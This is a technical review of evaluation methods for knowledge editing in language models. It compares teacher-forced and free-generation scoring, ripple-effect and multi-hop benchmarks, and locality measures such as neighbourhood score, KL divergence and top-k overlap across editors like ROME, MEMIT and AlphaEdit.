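The editors' ranking, as well as their scores, differs between the usual test and the realistic one. On edited questions, GRACE ranks second in the usual test and last in the realistic one, where ROME ranks first.

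The new dataset explains little of the drop. On zsRE, the same switch lowered the average over all editors and models from 0.956 to 0.438, and on CounterFact from 0.965 to 0.557. On QAEdit it went from 0.956 to 0.389. (The paper's headline figure of 38.5% is the average for Llama 2 7B Chat alone.)

To find out which test choice mattered, Yang and colleagues varied them on Llama 3 8B with 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results line up into a sequence in which each row makes one more change:

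| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.908 |
| Add task instructions | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.412 | 0.838 |
| Replace teacher forcing with free generation | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.592 |
| Replace token matching with a judge | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.003 | 0.482 |
| Let the model stop naturally | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 0.108 |

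Yang and colleagues attribute most of the inflation in scores to teacher forcing and to cutting the output off at the target's length. The cutoff seems to be the bigger problem, because letting the model stop naturally lowered the score more than any other change for every editor except GRACE, by 17 to 38 percentage points. Adding instructions before the question had already removed most of GRACE's score, which fits its poor results on reworded questions.

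The size of each drop depends on the order of the changes. With the bare question, switching to free generation did not lower FT-M's score as long as the evaluator still cut the answer at the target's length. Letting the model stop on its own then lowered the score from 1.000 to 0.202. Teacher forcing also fixes the length of the answer, so an evaluator who drops it also has to choose a stopping rule.

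Some of the text after the cut was repetition. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model gave Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name and then kept repeating it. In other cases, the extra text spoiled the answer: the target "April 1st" became "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". In the Röntgen case, the model has learned the fact but doesn't stop generating. This isn't very surprising for an editor like ROME, because its search for the new value rewards a high probability for the target and doesn't account for what comes next. A low realistic score can therefore mean either that the fact didn't change or that it did but the text is unusable. Judging each output both cut and in full distinguishes the two. ROME scored 0.783 on cut outputs and 0.556 on full ones, so more than half of its failures in the realistic test came after an answer that the judge would have accepted.

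Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another. In the realistic test, FT-M still got 53.1% of them right on Llama 2 7B Chat, 45.4% on Mistral 7B and 22.9% on Llama 3 8B. WISE got between 6.0% and 19.5%, and MEND, ROME, MEMIT and GRACE never got more than 2.2%. The editors other than FT-M averaged about 3%. The paper's text gives their average as 9.3%, but that figure includes FT-M.

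ROME also scored only 3% to 11% in the usual test, so the realistic test doesn't explain this collapse under repeated edits. Scores stayed low even when edits were grouped into batches, for the editors that allowed it. On Llama 3 8B, MEMIT did best with all 1,000 edits in one batch and FT-M with one edit at a time, but no setting reached 30%.

The study covers only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and leaves out methods that put the new fact in the prompt. It is strong evidence that the usual test exaggerates success, but these limits make it weaker evidence about how well the best available editor would do.

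### What editing researchers have changed since

Some newer papers have adopted the stricter test. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) cites Yang and colleagues and makes free generation a core measure because mistakes can't build up when the evaluator corrects every token. It also notes that existing editors often do well under teacher forcing but much worse in free generation after aggressive weight changes.

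The same group has partly revised the conclusion about fine-tuning. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, argue that fine-tuning failed in earlier comparisons because researchers trained on each fact until the model had learned it and then moved on to the next. Training repeatedly on all the facts in small batches, as in ordinary training, worked substantially better, and the choice of weights to tune also mattered. They used these findings to build an editor, LocFT-BF. Repeated passes are better suited to edits that are all available at once than to edits that arrive one at a time over months, so the paper doesn't fully address the result at 1,000 sequential edits.

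Other papers, including *KLOD*, still use the older scores. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a CounterFact efficacy of 97.78 for AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B. Yang and colleagues also found near-perfect results in the usual test, so this figure doesn't refute them.

### Consequences of the edit

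All the scores so far use the edited question or a rewording of it, so they don't test whether the model also learned what follows from the edit. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also place the tower in Italy. A model that still places it in France has learned the new sentence but little of what it implies.

Yao and colleagues proposed a score called portability for this. For each edit they collect a set $P$ of questions whose answers depend on the new fact, and compute

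$$\mathrm{Portability}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(x,y)\in P}\mathbb{1}[\hat y(x)=y].$$

Here $\hat y(x)$ is the model's most probable answer to question $x$, and $y$ is the correct answer. The first type of question uses another name for the subject, the second reverses the relation so that the new answer becomes the subject, and the third requires a further step of reasoning. In an example of the third type, an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, and the test question asks which city Humphrey lived in as a student. The answer should change from Dublin to Ann Arbor. GPT-4 wrote the questions of this type, and Yao and colleagues removed those for which the model didn't already know the linking fact, which here is that the University of Michigan is in Ann Arbor.

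On GPT-J, success on the edited question said little about the rest (all figures are percentages):

| Editor | Edited question (zsRE) | Another name | Reversed relation | One further step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 90.2 | 17.8 | 1.3 | 5.5 |
| MEND | 98.2 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 11.3 |
| ROME | 99.2 | 37.4 | 46.4 | 50.9 |
| MEMIT | 99.2 | 27.7 | 47.7 | 52.7 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 88.8 | 93.0 | 55.4 |

IKE puts the new fact in the prompt, along with some example edits, and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

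RippleEdits, the benchmark that Cohen, Biran and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, sorts the related facts more finely. It has 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects, with about 19 to 27 test questions per edit. The paper illustrates its six categories with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

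- Logical generalization: Prince is now Carminowe's sibling too.
- Compositionality I: the professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's.
- Compositionality II: Carminowe is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince.
- Subject aliasing: Carminowe is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson, which is Prince's full name.
- Preservation: Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling.
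- Relation specificity: Prince's mother is still the same person.

Preservation and relation specificity concern facts that should stay as they were, so they measure locality. An average over all six categories mixes the two questions, and it can flatter an editor. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on popular subjects:

| Category | ROME | New fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
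| Logical generalization | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| Compositionality I | 37.4 | 85.1 |
| Compositionality II | 16.2 | 67.6 |
| Subject aliasing | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 20.6 | 78.0 |
| Average of all six | 49.4 | 81.3 |

ROME's average on the three categories that require reasoning from the edit is only 25.2.

Popular subjects were often harder to edit consistently, perhaps because the model stores more facts that depend on the edited one. With GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8 for logical generalization on random facts and 5.5 on popular ones. Cohen and colleagues read 200 of the wrong answers that LLaMA gave after ROME edits. The model gave the old answer in 20.5% of cases, avoided answering in 45% and gave a different wrong answer in 34.5%. A test that checked only whether the old answer had disappeared would have passed about four fifths of these failures.

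RippleEdits scores answers fairly generously. The model writes up to 20 tokens, and the answer counts as correct if any accepted name for the target appears in them. More importantly, the benchmark scores an edit's consequences only if the edit itself worked. This makes comparisons between editors risky, because they may be scored on different numbers of edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied 100 edits under several conditions, and the number that worked and were therefore counted ranged from 18 to 99. The benchmark also drops questions that the model couldn't answer before the edit, which is fair, since an editor shouldn't lose points for facts the model lacked.

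Suppose editor A succeeds on 18 of 100 edits and gets 60% of the consequences of those successful edits right, while editor B succeeds on 99 and gets 40% right. The benchmark ranks A first because it compares only accuracy on consequences. If failed edits count as zero, A scores $0.18\times0.60=0.11$ and B scores $0.99\times0.40=0.40$. A paper should report both the edit success rate and the accuracy on consequences.

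### Newer results on propagation

In 2026, editors still changed the target fact more reliably than its logical consequences. Huang, Liu and colleagues made 839 edits to popular subjects from RippleEdits, in groups of ten. On Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit got 99.2% of the edits themselves right, 62.6% of the questions that used another name for the subject, and 60.5% of the logical consequences. Their own editor, JNO, which plans the new fact and its neighbours together, raised the score for logical consequences to 72.1% but lowered success on the edits themselves to 96.2%.

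Even these figures may overstate how well the older editors propagate an edit to related facts. To make the comparison fair, the researchers also gave every editor the related facts to edit as a batch. An editor that receives "the tower is in Italy" as a separate edit hasn't inferred it from "the tower is in Rome". This may partly explain why AlphaEdit did so much worse on logical consequences in the tests reported in *SUIT*, though those tests differed in other ways too.

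Multi-hop questions, which chain two or more facts, are harder still. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ROME to edit GPT-J and asked it 599 two-step questions from the MQuAKE benchmark. To answer "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?", for example, the model must first identify the Burj Khalifa and then its country. They edited the fact for the first step in 240 cases and the fact for the second step in 359.

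With an edit to layer 5, the model answered rewordings of the edited fact with 92.5% accuracy for first-step edits and 79.7% for second-step edits. On the two-step questions, the scores were 28.3% and 3.9%. He et al. attribute part of this to the model's tendency to identify the building in its early layers and look up the country in later ones. If an edit has written "the Burj Khalifa is in Spain" into an early layer, the calculation has already passed that layer by the time the model looks up the country.

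As a remedy, they wrote the same fact into six layers between 5 and 20, which raised the average of the two scores from 16.1% to 31.6%. All of the gain came from second-step edits, which rose from 3.9% to 39.8%, while first-step edits fell from 28.3% to 23.3%. In a second-step edit, the edited answer is also the right answer to the two-step question, so a model that answers "Spain" to every prompt involving the Burj Khalifa, or to even more prompts, would pass. There are signs that this happened. On 100 CounterFact records, the score on neighbouring facts fell from 76.3 to 17.0, and He and colleagues list the overuse of edited answers among ROME's failures. Efficacy was 100 before and after the change, so it reflected neither the gain nor the damage.

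The prompt in this experiment encouraged the model to answer directly. A model that first wrote "The tallest building is the Burj Khalifa" could then name the country in one step, so multi-hop scores with and without written reasoning aren't comparable.

### Whether consequences belong to success

Researchers disagree about whether an edit has succeeded if it changes the target fact but not the facts that follow from it. Mitchell and colleagues, in the SERAC paper, counted entailed questions as in scope, so a wrong answer to one directly lowered the edit success score. Cohen and colleagues also argue that testing only one fact and its rewordings is too limited, but their benchmark first checks whether the edit worked and then scores its consequences. Yang and colleagues left portability out of their study because they were interested in updating knowledge and considered portability a test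 of reasoning.

The disagreement is partly about what an edit is for. A developer who corrects the name of a prime minister presumably wants the model to stop giving the old name in answers about the cabinet too. By that standard, an editor that corrects only the answer to the direct question has failed. But ROME was meant to change only one fact in one direction. Meng and colleagues say that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the reversed sentence need separate edits. Some consequences of a false edit are also debatable, and a weak model may fail a two-step question even when it can recall both facts.

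To test whether the editing method is responsible for a model's errors, evaluators can put the new fact in the unedited model's prompt and ask the same questions. On popular subjects, LLaMA got 57.2% of the logical consequences right with the fact in its prompt and 22.0% after a ROME edit. A general inability to reason about such facts can't explain the 35-point difference, so it can be attributed to the editing method. The errors that remain with the fact in the prompt might come from the model or the benchmark.

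Edit success should therefore probably include rewordings and other names for the subject, since they test the same fact, while entailed and multi-hop questions get a separate score. A combined score would hide whether an editor failed to write the fact or wrote it where the model doesn't use it when reasoning. But a developer who needs the model to get the fact's consequences right should treat the second score as a requirement too.

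### Which score to use

For short answers, such as names, places and dates, the evaluator should use the kind of prompt that users will write and let the model generate freely until it stops naturally. A program can then compare the full text with a list of accepted answers, ignoring capitals and punctuation. This check is quick and easy to reproduce, and it won't accept a correct answer that the model goes on to contradict. Exact match does reject some good answers, such as "It's in Rome" for "Rome", and Yang and colleagues found that a language model's judgments agreed with people's better than exact match did. Sending only the non-matching answers to a judge fixes most of this problem with little extra work. The probability comparison is still useful for diagnosis because it can detect an edit that moved the model in the right direction without changing its answer, but evaluators should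 report the two probabilities alongside it.

Exact match is nearly useless for answers of a sentence or more, since a correct answer can take many forms. Token accuracy, by contrast, is too lenient. A model that predicts each token correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets a whole 20-token answer right with a probability of only $0.95^{20}\approx0.36$. For these longer answers, the judge should see the question, the target and the complete output, with explicit instructions on how to treat repetition and contradictions. People should check a sample of its decisions. The same judge should also score the base model's answers to the same questions, so that its leniency isn't mistaken for a successful edit.

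## Scoring whether neighbouring facts were preserved

To test whether an edit left neighbouring facts alone, researchers using CounterFact usually turn the efficacy comparison around. Each neighbourhood prompt shares the edit prompt's old answer, $o^c$, which should stay more probable than the new answer, $o^*$. For $M$ neighbourhood prompts $n_1,\dots,n_M$, Meng and colleagues define the neighbourhood score as

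$$\mathrm{NS}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[P(o^c\mid n_j)>P(o^*\mid n_j)\big],$$

where both probabilities come from the edited model. The neighbourhood magnitude is the average of $P(o^c)-P(o^*)$ over the same prompts.

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, reproduce a full CounterFact record. The edit changes the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux from French to English, and the ten neighbourhood prompts ask about other native speakers of French. Here are four of those people, with invented probabilities:

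| Person | Base model: French / English | Base model's top answer | Edited model: French / English | Edited model's top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Léon Blum | 0.60 / 0.05 | French | 0.45 / 0.20 | French |
| Montesquieu | 0.50 / 0.05 | French | 0.12 / 0.10 | Latin |
| Maurice Genevoix | 0.04 / 0.08 | English | 0.04 / 0.08 | English |
| Raymond Barre | 0.05 / 0.10 | English | 0.30 / 0.20 | French |

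The edited model ranks French above English for everyone except Genevoix, so its neighbourhood score is 0.75. The base model's score is 0.50, which makes the edit look like an improvement even though the magnitude fell from 0.23 to 0.08. Montesquieu passes even though the edited model's top answer for him is now Latin.

The real record also weights facts unevenly. Three of its ten prompts are about the politician François Bayrou, so a change to one fact about him can lower the record's score by 30 points.

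### Still correct, or still the same?

Researchers use "locality" and "specificity" for two different questions: whether the edited model's answer is correct, and whether it matches the base model's. In the example, each model's top answer is right for two of the four people, so accuracy stays at 0.50, but the models agree only about Blum and Genevoix. The edit made the answer about Montesquieu wrong and the one about Barre right.

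Papers use both meanings, sometimes for the same dataset. Meng and colleagues' specificity score on zsRE is accuracy against the dataset's answer, while *MetaKE* (2026) defines specificity on zsRE as reproducing the model's own top prediction from before the edit. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) also requires the response to stay the same, whereas *HiEdit* (2026) still uses CounterFact's comparison of two answers. Readers can usually tell which meaning a table uses from the unedited model's row. A score of 100 there means the metric measures agreement with the base model, while 24 or 83 means it measures something closer to correctness.

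Measuring agreement needs no labels, which helps because labels can be poor. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models*, inspected 128 CounterFact examples and judged 36.9% of the out-of-scope ones to be wrongly labelled. However, a model also scores well on agreement for keeping its mistakes. That is reasonable if the aim is to detect side effects, because an accidental correction also shows that the edit affected a fact it shouldn't have.

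A third option combines the two questions and counts only the facts that the base model had right and the edited model gets wrong. Huang, Liu and colleagues call the share of such facts the negative ripple rate:

$$\mathrm{NRR}=\frac{1}{|C_s|}\sum_{j\in C_s}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_j)=o_j \;\text{and}\; f^+(x_j)\neq o_j\big].$$

Here $C_s$ is the set of facts to preserve, $f$ is the base model and $f^+$ is the edited one. In the example, only Montesquieu counts, so the rate is 0.25. Dividing by the two facts the base model knew, instead of all four, would give 0.50, which is easier to interpret as the share of knowledge lost. For GPT-J on the RippleEdits benchmark, the rate averaged 64.74% over five editors. AlphaEdit had the highest rate, 71.19%, despite its safeguard for existing facts.

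### Three objections to scoring against the dataset's answers

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), argues that locality scores should not depend on the dataset's answers. One objection is that those answers are a poor substitute for the base model's own. The model may give a different answer, or the same answer in other words, such as "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

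Another problem is that the usual scores partly measure how well the words of an answer fit together, regardless of the question. Suppose an edited model gives "Illinois" a probability of 0.10 as the first word of an answer and "Massachusetts" 0.08. If "Institute of Technology" then follows with probability 0.5 after "Illinois" and 0.9 after "Massachusetts", the full names get 0.050 and 0.072. The Massachusetts name scores higher because it is a more familiar phrase. Token accuracy under teacher forcing has a similar bias.

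The remaining objection is that the neighbourhood score records only a pass or a fail for each prompt, so it can miss large changes in the model's behaviour. If the probability of "Paris" drops from 0.90 to 0.30 while that of "Rome" rises to 0.25, the score doesn't change, because "Paris" is still more likely.

To see how common the first two problems are, Liu, Xu and colleagues sampled 2,000 locality questions from each dataset and put them to Llama-3-8B-Instruct before any editing. Another model, gpt-5-nano, judged whether each response agreed with the dataset's answer. They then applied the usual scores to the two groups separately:

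| Questions | Share of sample | Exact match | Usual looser score |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, model agrees with dataset | 33% | 0.5% | 40.6% (token accuracy) |
| zsRE, model disagrees | 67% | 0.0% | 37.6% (token accuracy) |
| CounterFact, model agrees with dataset | 51% | 35.7% | 97.6% (neighbourhood score) |
| CounterFact, model disagrees | 49% | 0.0% | 81.2% (neighbourhood score) |

On zsRE, exact match marked as wrong nearly every answer that the judge had accepted, probably because chat models tend to reply in sentences. Token accuracy was only three points higher on questions the model got right than on those it got wrong, so it is a poor indicator of whether the model has the knowledge that an edit is supposed to preserve.

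The CounterFact result is less clear. A score of 81.2% on questions that the model got wrong could come from familiar phrasing, as Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest, or from partial knowledge. For example, a model might rank French above English for a person from Paris without making French its top answer.

### KL divergence and top-k overlap

Their alternative is to compare the edited model directly with the base model. They give both models the question and take the probabilities for the next token, which is the first token of the answer. With $f_\theta$ for the base model and $f_{\theta^*}$ for the edited one, the first measure is the KL divergence introduced earlier:

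$$L_{\mathrm{KL}}(q)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(q)\,\|\,f_{\theta^*}(q)\big).$$

KL divergence has no upper limit, and a value such as 0.43 means little by itself. They therefore add a percentage, the top-k overlap. If $S_k(q,\theta)$ is the set of the $k$ most probable next tokens, then

$$L_{\text{top-}k}(q)=\frac{|S_k(q,\theta)\cap S_k(q,\theta^*)|}{k}.$$

For the Louvre, suppose the base model's five most probable tokens are "Paris", "the", "Lyon", "France" and "Rome", and the edited model's are "Paris", "Rome", "the", "Italy" and "Milan". The lists share three tokens, so the top-5 overlap is 0.6. The top-1 overlap is 1 because both lists start with "Paris".

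Top-$k$ overlap ignores the order and probability of tokens within the list. If "Rome" replaced "Paris" as the top token but the same five tokens stayed on the list, the top-5 overlap would be 1 and the top-1 overlap would be 0. It is therefore best to report overlap for at least two values of $k$.

### Varying the preservation penalty

To compare the old and new scores, Liu, Xu and colleagues needed edits with known differences in how strongly they protected other knowledge. MEMIT has a setting for this. It chooses its update $\Delta$ to a weight matrix $W$ by minimising

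$$\sum_i\|(W+\Delta)k_i-m_i\|^2+\lambda\sum_j\|\Delta k_j\|^2.$$

The first sum makes each edited fact's key $k_i$ produce the desired output $m_i$. The second is a penalty on changing the output for keys $k_j$ sampled from other knowledge, and $\lambda$ sets its weight, usually 15,000. The researchers tried five values over four orders of magnitude, from 150 to 1,500,000, and made 2,000 edits in a single batch each time. From the strongest penalty to the weakest, the average disturbance $\|\Delta k_j\|$ in layer 4 grew nearly 3,000-fold in the CounterFact runs. These are the scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

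| $\lambda$ | CounterFact: neighbourhood score | CounterFact: KL | CounterFact: top-1 overlap | CounterFact: top-10 overlap | zsRE: token accuracy | zsRE: top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 38.5 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 | 93.7 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 0.127 | 86.5 | 83.2 | 42.2 | 56.0 |
| 15,000 | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 | 73.8 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
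| 1,500 | 87.2 | 0.539 | 74.3 | 71.2 | 43.1 | 38.4 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 | 70.8 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

On CounterFact, exact match and the neighbourhood score each changed by about 2.5% of their possible range, while top-$k$ overlap changed by 26% to 29%, depending on $k$.

Liu, Xu and colleagues also checked whether each score put the six models in the right order, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. KL divergence and overlap both reached 1.00. The neighbourhood score reached 0.87, which is stronger than the weak correlation they describe. It reversed only one of the 15 pairs, placing the lightest edit just above the unedited model. Its problem on CounterFact is that the models' scores differ so little that noise could easily hide the differences.

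A worse problem with token accuracy on zsRE is that it mostly rose as the protection got weaker. The paper gives its correlation as 0.60, but that is an absolute value, and the actual correlation has the wrong sign. One possible reason is that 2,000 edits with short answers also train the model to answer in the dataset's style. The mismatch was extreme for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at $\lambda=150{,}000$, where token accuracy was 46.5%, eight points above the unedited model's, but the top next token matched the base model's on only 17.0% of questions.

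The neighbourhood score was more sensitive on other models, so its insensitivity in the table is partly specific to Llama 3. Over the same range of penalties, it fell from 85.8 to 68.5 for Qwen, falling at every step, and from 77.8 to 68.4 for GPT-2 XL. KL divergence had a correlation of only 0.73 for Qwen on zsRE because it fell slightly at the weakest penalty.

The test also favours the new measures somewhat. The penalty limits how far the edited model's internal outputs move from the base model's, and KL divergence and overlap measure how far its final outputs move, so it would be surprising if these measures didn't track the penalty. The experiment shows that the new measures detect movement well, but it doesn't show how much of that movement is lost knowledge.

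### Comparing ten editors

Liu, Xu and colleagues then ran ten editors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, again with 2,000 edits in one batch. Six of them illustrate the differences:

| Editor | CounterFact: efficacy | CounterFact: neighbourhood score | CounterFact: KL | CounterFact: top-1 overlap | zsRE: token accuracy | zsRE: KL | zsRE: top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 97.4 | 87.7 | 0.43 | 76.8 | 43.3 | 0.59 | 46.0 |
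| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 87.2 | 0.63 | 71.2 | 45.3 | 0.92 | 32.6 |
| AdaEdit | 99.0 | 84.1 | 1.09 | 62.4 | 48.0 | 2.19 | 13.8 |
| PMET | 99.2 | 83.9 | 1.15 | 61.2 | 47.8 | 2.29 | 13.1 |
| RLEdit | 57.8 | 49.2 | 5.62 | 2.6 | 36.7 | 3.51 | 1.7 |
| WISE | 18.0 | 83.4 | 0.09 | 97.7 | 39.3 | 1.75 | 53.1 |

MEMIT and AlphaEdit are nearly tied on CounterFact by the older scores, and AlphaEdit is two points ahead on zsRE. Under the newer scores, AlphaEdit changed the model more on both datasets, and its top-1 overlap on zsRE was 13 points lower than MEMIT's. This is consistent with AlphaEdit's design, which replaces MEMIT's penalty with a projection that is only approximate. The comparison doesn't fully test AlphaEdit, because its update also includes a term that protects earlier edits in a sequence, and a single batch has no earlier edits.

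AdaEdit and PMET have the best token accuracy on zsRE but nearly the lowest overlap. WISE has excellent overlap on CounterFact because it changed the model very little. Its efficacy is 18.0, compared with 7.6 for the unedited model.

If an editor's tendency to disturb other facts is a stable property, editors should rank similarly on CounterFact and zsRE. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.93 for the success scores, 0.82 for the new locality measures and 0.10 for the old ones. The last correlation may be low partly because the old measures differ between the datasets. They include the neighbourhood score on CounterFact but token accuracy on zsRE.

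### What the next token leaves out

Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities after the question's last token don't capture everything about a generated answer, such as dependencies later in the answer or other valid continuations. They also note that the strength of the penalty doesn't fully determine how well other knowledge survives.

The first limit can cause errors in both directions. If a model answers "It is in Paris" before an edit and "It is in Rome" after it, the first token is "It" both times, so the overlap can be perfect even though the fact changed. If the answer changes from "The Louvre is in Paris" to "Paris", the first token changes but the fact doesn't. Such changes in style could explain some of the low overlap on zsRE, especially since exact match rose from 0.2% to 5.2% at MEMIT's usual penalty. To tell changes in style from changes in fact, an evaluator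 can let both models answer freely and have a judge decide whether the answers mean the same thing. This takes more work, but a sample of a few hundred questions would show how reliable the overlap is.

Huang, Liu and colleagues have already adopted KL divergence and top-k overlap as additional locality results for their editor, alongside the older scores.

### Other facts about the edited subject

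So far, the question has been how to score a prompt. The choice of neighbour can matter even more. Chen, Zhang and colleagues collected other Wikidata facts about each edited subject, turned them into questions with CounterFact's templates, and made 1,024 edits one after another. They measured how often the edited system kept the base model's prediction:

| Editor | Questions about neighbouring subjects | Unrelated questions about the edited subject |
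|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 89.3% | 33.1% |
| SERAC with extra training examples | 89.4% | 63.4% |
| EREN | 97.0% | 95.9% |

Chen and colleagues think SERAC's scope classifier learned to rely on the subject's name. If the memory held an edit about the Eiffel Tower's location, the classifier would then treat a question about the tower's height as relevant. Adding similar but unrelated questions to the training data helped with edited subjects but made almost no difference to neighbouring ones, which supports this explanation.

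EREN, the researchers' own editor, stores edits as text notes, retrieves the five closest to a question, and prompts the model to check whether they contain the answer before using them. SERAC was trained only on zsRE, so its score might improve with training on data closer to the test. Still, an evaluator who used only the first column would have missed SERAC's main weakness.

Editors that change weights have a similar problem for a different reason. The spillover from an edit grows with the similarity between keys, and ROME takes its key from the last token of the subject's name. In "The Eiffel Tower was designed by", the relation comes after that token and cannot affect the key. The key is therefore almost the same as in the edit prompt, and the edit applies at nearly full strength. To limit the damage, ROME penalises changes to the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a", but it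 does this for only that one prompt.

Newer editors seem to have reduced this problem but not solved it. When Huang, Liu and colleagues ran RippleEdits tests on Llama 3 8B, ROME scored 36.1 for relation specificity, AlphaEdit 55.7 and JNO 72.4.

### Mentioning the edit first

A neighbourhood prompt normally appears alone, but in a real conversation the edited subject may have come up earlier. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues noticed that mentioning the subject first could reveal side effects of the edit. After ROME was used to edit GPT-2 medium to place the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre could lead the model to complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They called such edits "loud facts".

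Their benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement before every neighbourhood prompt. "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" now comes before "The native language of Montesquieu is", and the right answer is still French. They tested single edits to GPT-J:

| Editor | Neighbourhood score, CounterFact | Neighbourhood score, CounterFact+ | Points lost to the edit, CounterFact | Points lost to the edit, CounterFact+ |
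|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.63 | – | – |
| FT-L | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

The unedited model also does worse when the prompt has just mentioned English, perhaps because language models tend to repeat recent words. The last two columns therefore subtract each score from the unedited model's score on the same prompts. MEMIT has the best locality on the ordinary test, but FT-L has the best on CounterFact+. However, Meng and colleagues found that FT-L's edits often fail on rewordings.

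Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also proposed KL divergence as a locality score, three years before Liu, Xu and colleagues used it. One reason was that an edit to Rome can make related words such as "Vatican" more probable, which a comparison of "Paris" and "Rome" can't detect. Adding the edited statement multiplied the divergence by about 5 for ROME, 11 for MEMIT and 1.6 for FT-L. The values are tiny, around 0.00001 for MEMIT, whereas Liu, Xu and colleagues report 0.43 for MEMIT on Llama 3. The smaller value is for one edit, which should do less damage than the 2,000 behind the larger one, but it may also have been averaged over the vocabulary instead of summed. It is safest to compare KL values only within one paper.

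CounterFact+ used older models and didn't test several simultaneous edits or longer conversations. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, repeated this kind of test on newer models with 1,683 facts, one edit at a time, and added questions about other properties of the edited subject. For Llama 3 8B, the percentages of prompts on which the true answer beat the edited one were:

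| Editor | Neighbouring subject | Other property of the edited subject | Neighbouring subject after the edited statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 92.7 | 64.3 |
| ROME | 82.2 | 29.4 | 52.2 |
| MEMIT | 82.5 | 17.4 | 30.6 |
| PMET | 81.1 | 19.8 | 32.1 |

A single edit lowered the ordinary neighbourhood score by about five points and the score for other properties of the edited subject by more than 60. For example, a model taught that the Eiffel Tower is in New York may also give "New York" as the tower's colour.

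Wang and colleagues trace much of this to attention, the part of the model that determines how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. After an edit, some attention heads put too much weight on the edited subject. When they restored the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers of an edited GPT-J, the probability of the edited answer fell by 54.0% on one of the two harder tests and 89.6% on the other. This is better evidence of a cause than the correlation they also found.

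### Probing between the prompts

All of these tests depend on someone having written the right question. *Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes EVK-Bench, a benchmark that generates its own test inputs. A language model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. EVK-Bench adds random noise to the embeddings of an edit prompt's subject tokens, its relation tokens or all of its tokens. It makes three noisy versions of each of 2,000 CounterFact prompts, giving 6,000 inputs that correspond to no exact wording.

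The base model and the edited model both process the same noisy input. The evaluator then compares their internal states at the final token, $h_{\text{pre}}$ and $h_{\text{post}}$, by cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{ES}=\frac{h_{\text{pre}}\cdot h_{\text{post}}}{\|h_{\text{pre}}\|\,\|h_{\text{post}}\|}.$$

This is embedding stability. It is 1 if the two states point in the same direction, and the paper multiplies it by 100. Text stability is the same calculation on 5,000 ordinary text prompts related to the edits. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the results were:

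| Editor | Neighbourhood score | Embedding stability | Text stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 100 | 100 |
| ROME | 45.2 | 52.1 | 50.6 |
| MEMIT | 70.1 | 83.7 | 71.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 77.2 | 83.3 | 74.0 |

AlphaEdit beats MEMIT by seven points on neighbourhood prompts, but the two score almost the same on embedding stability. AlphaEdit's advantage may be smaller away from the familiar test prompts. The similar scores could also reflect how hard embedding stability is to interpret. A similarity of 83 can't be converted into a number of wrong answers, because a noisy input needn't correspond to a real fact and so may have no correct answer to check.

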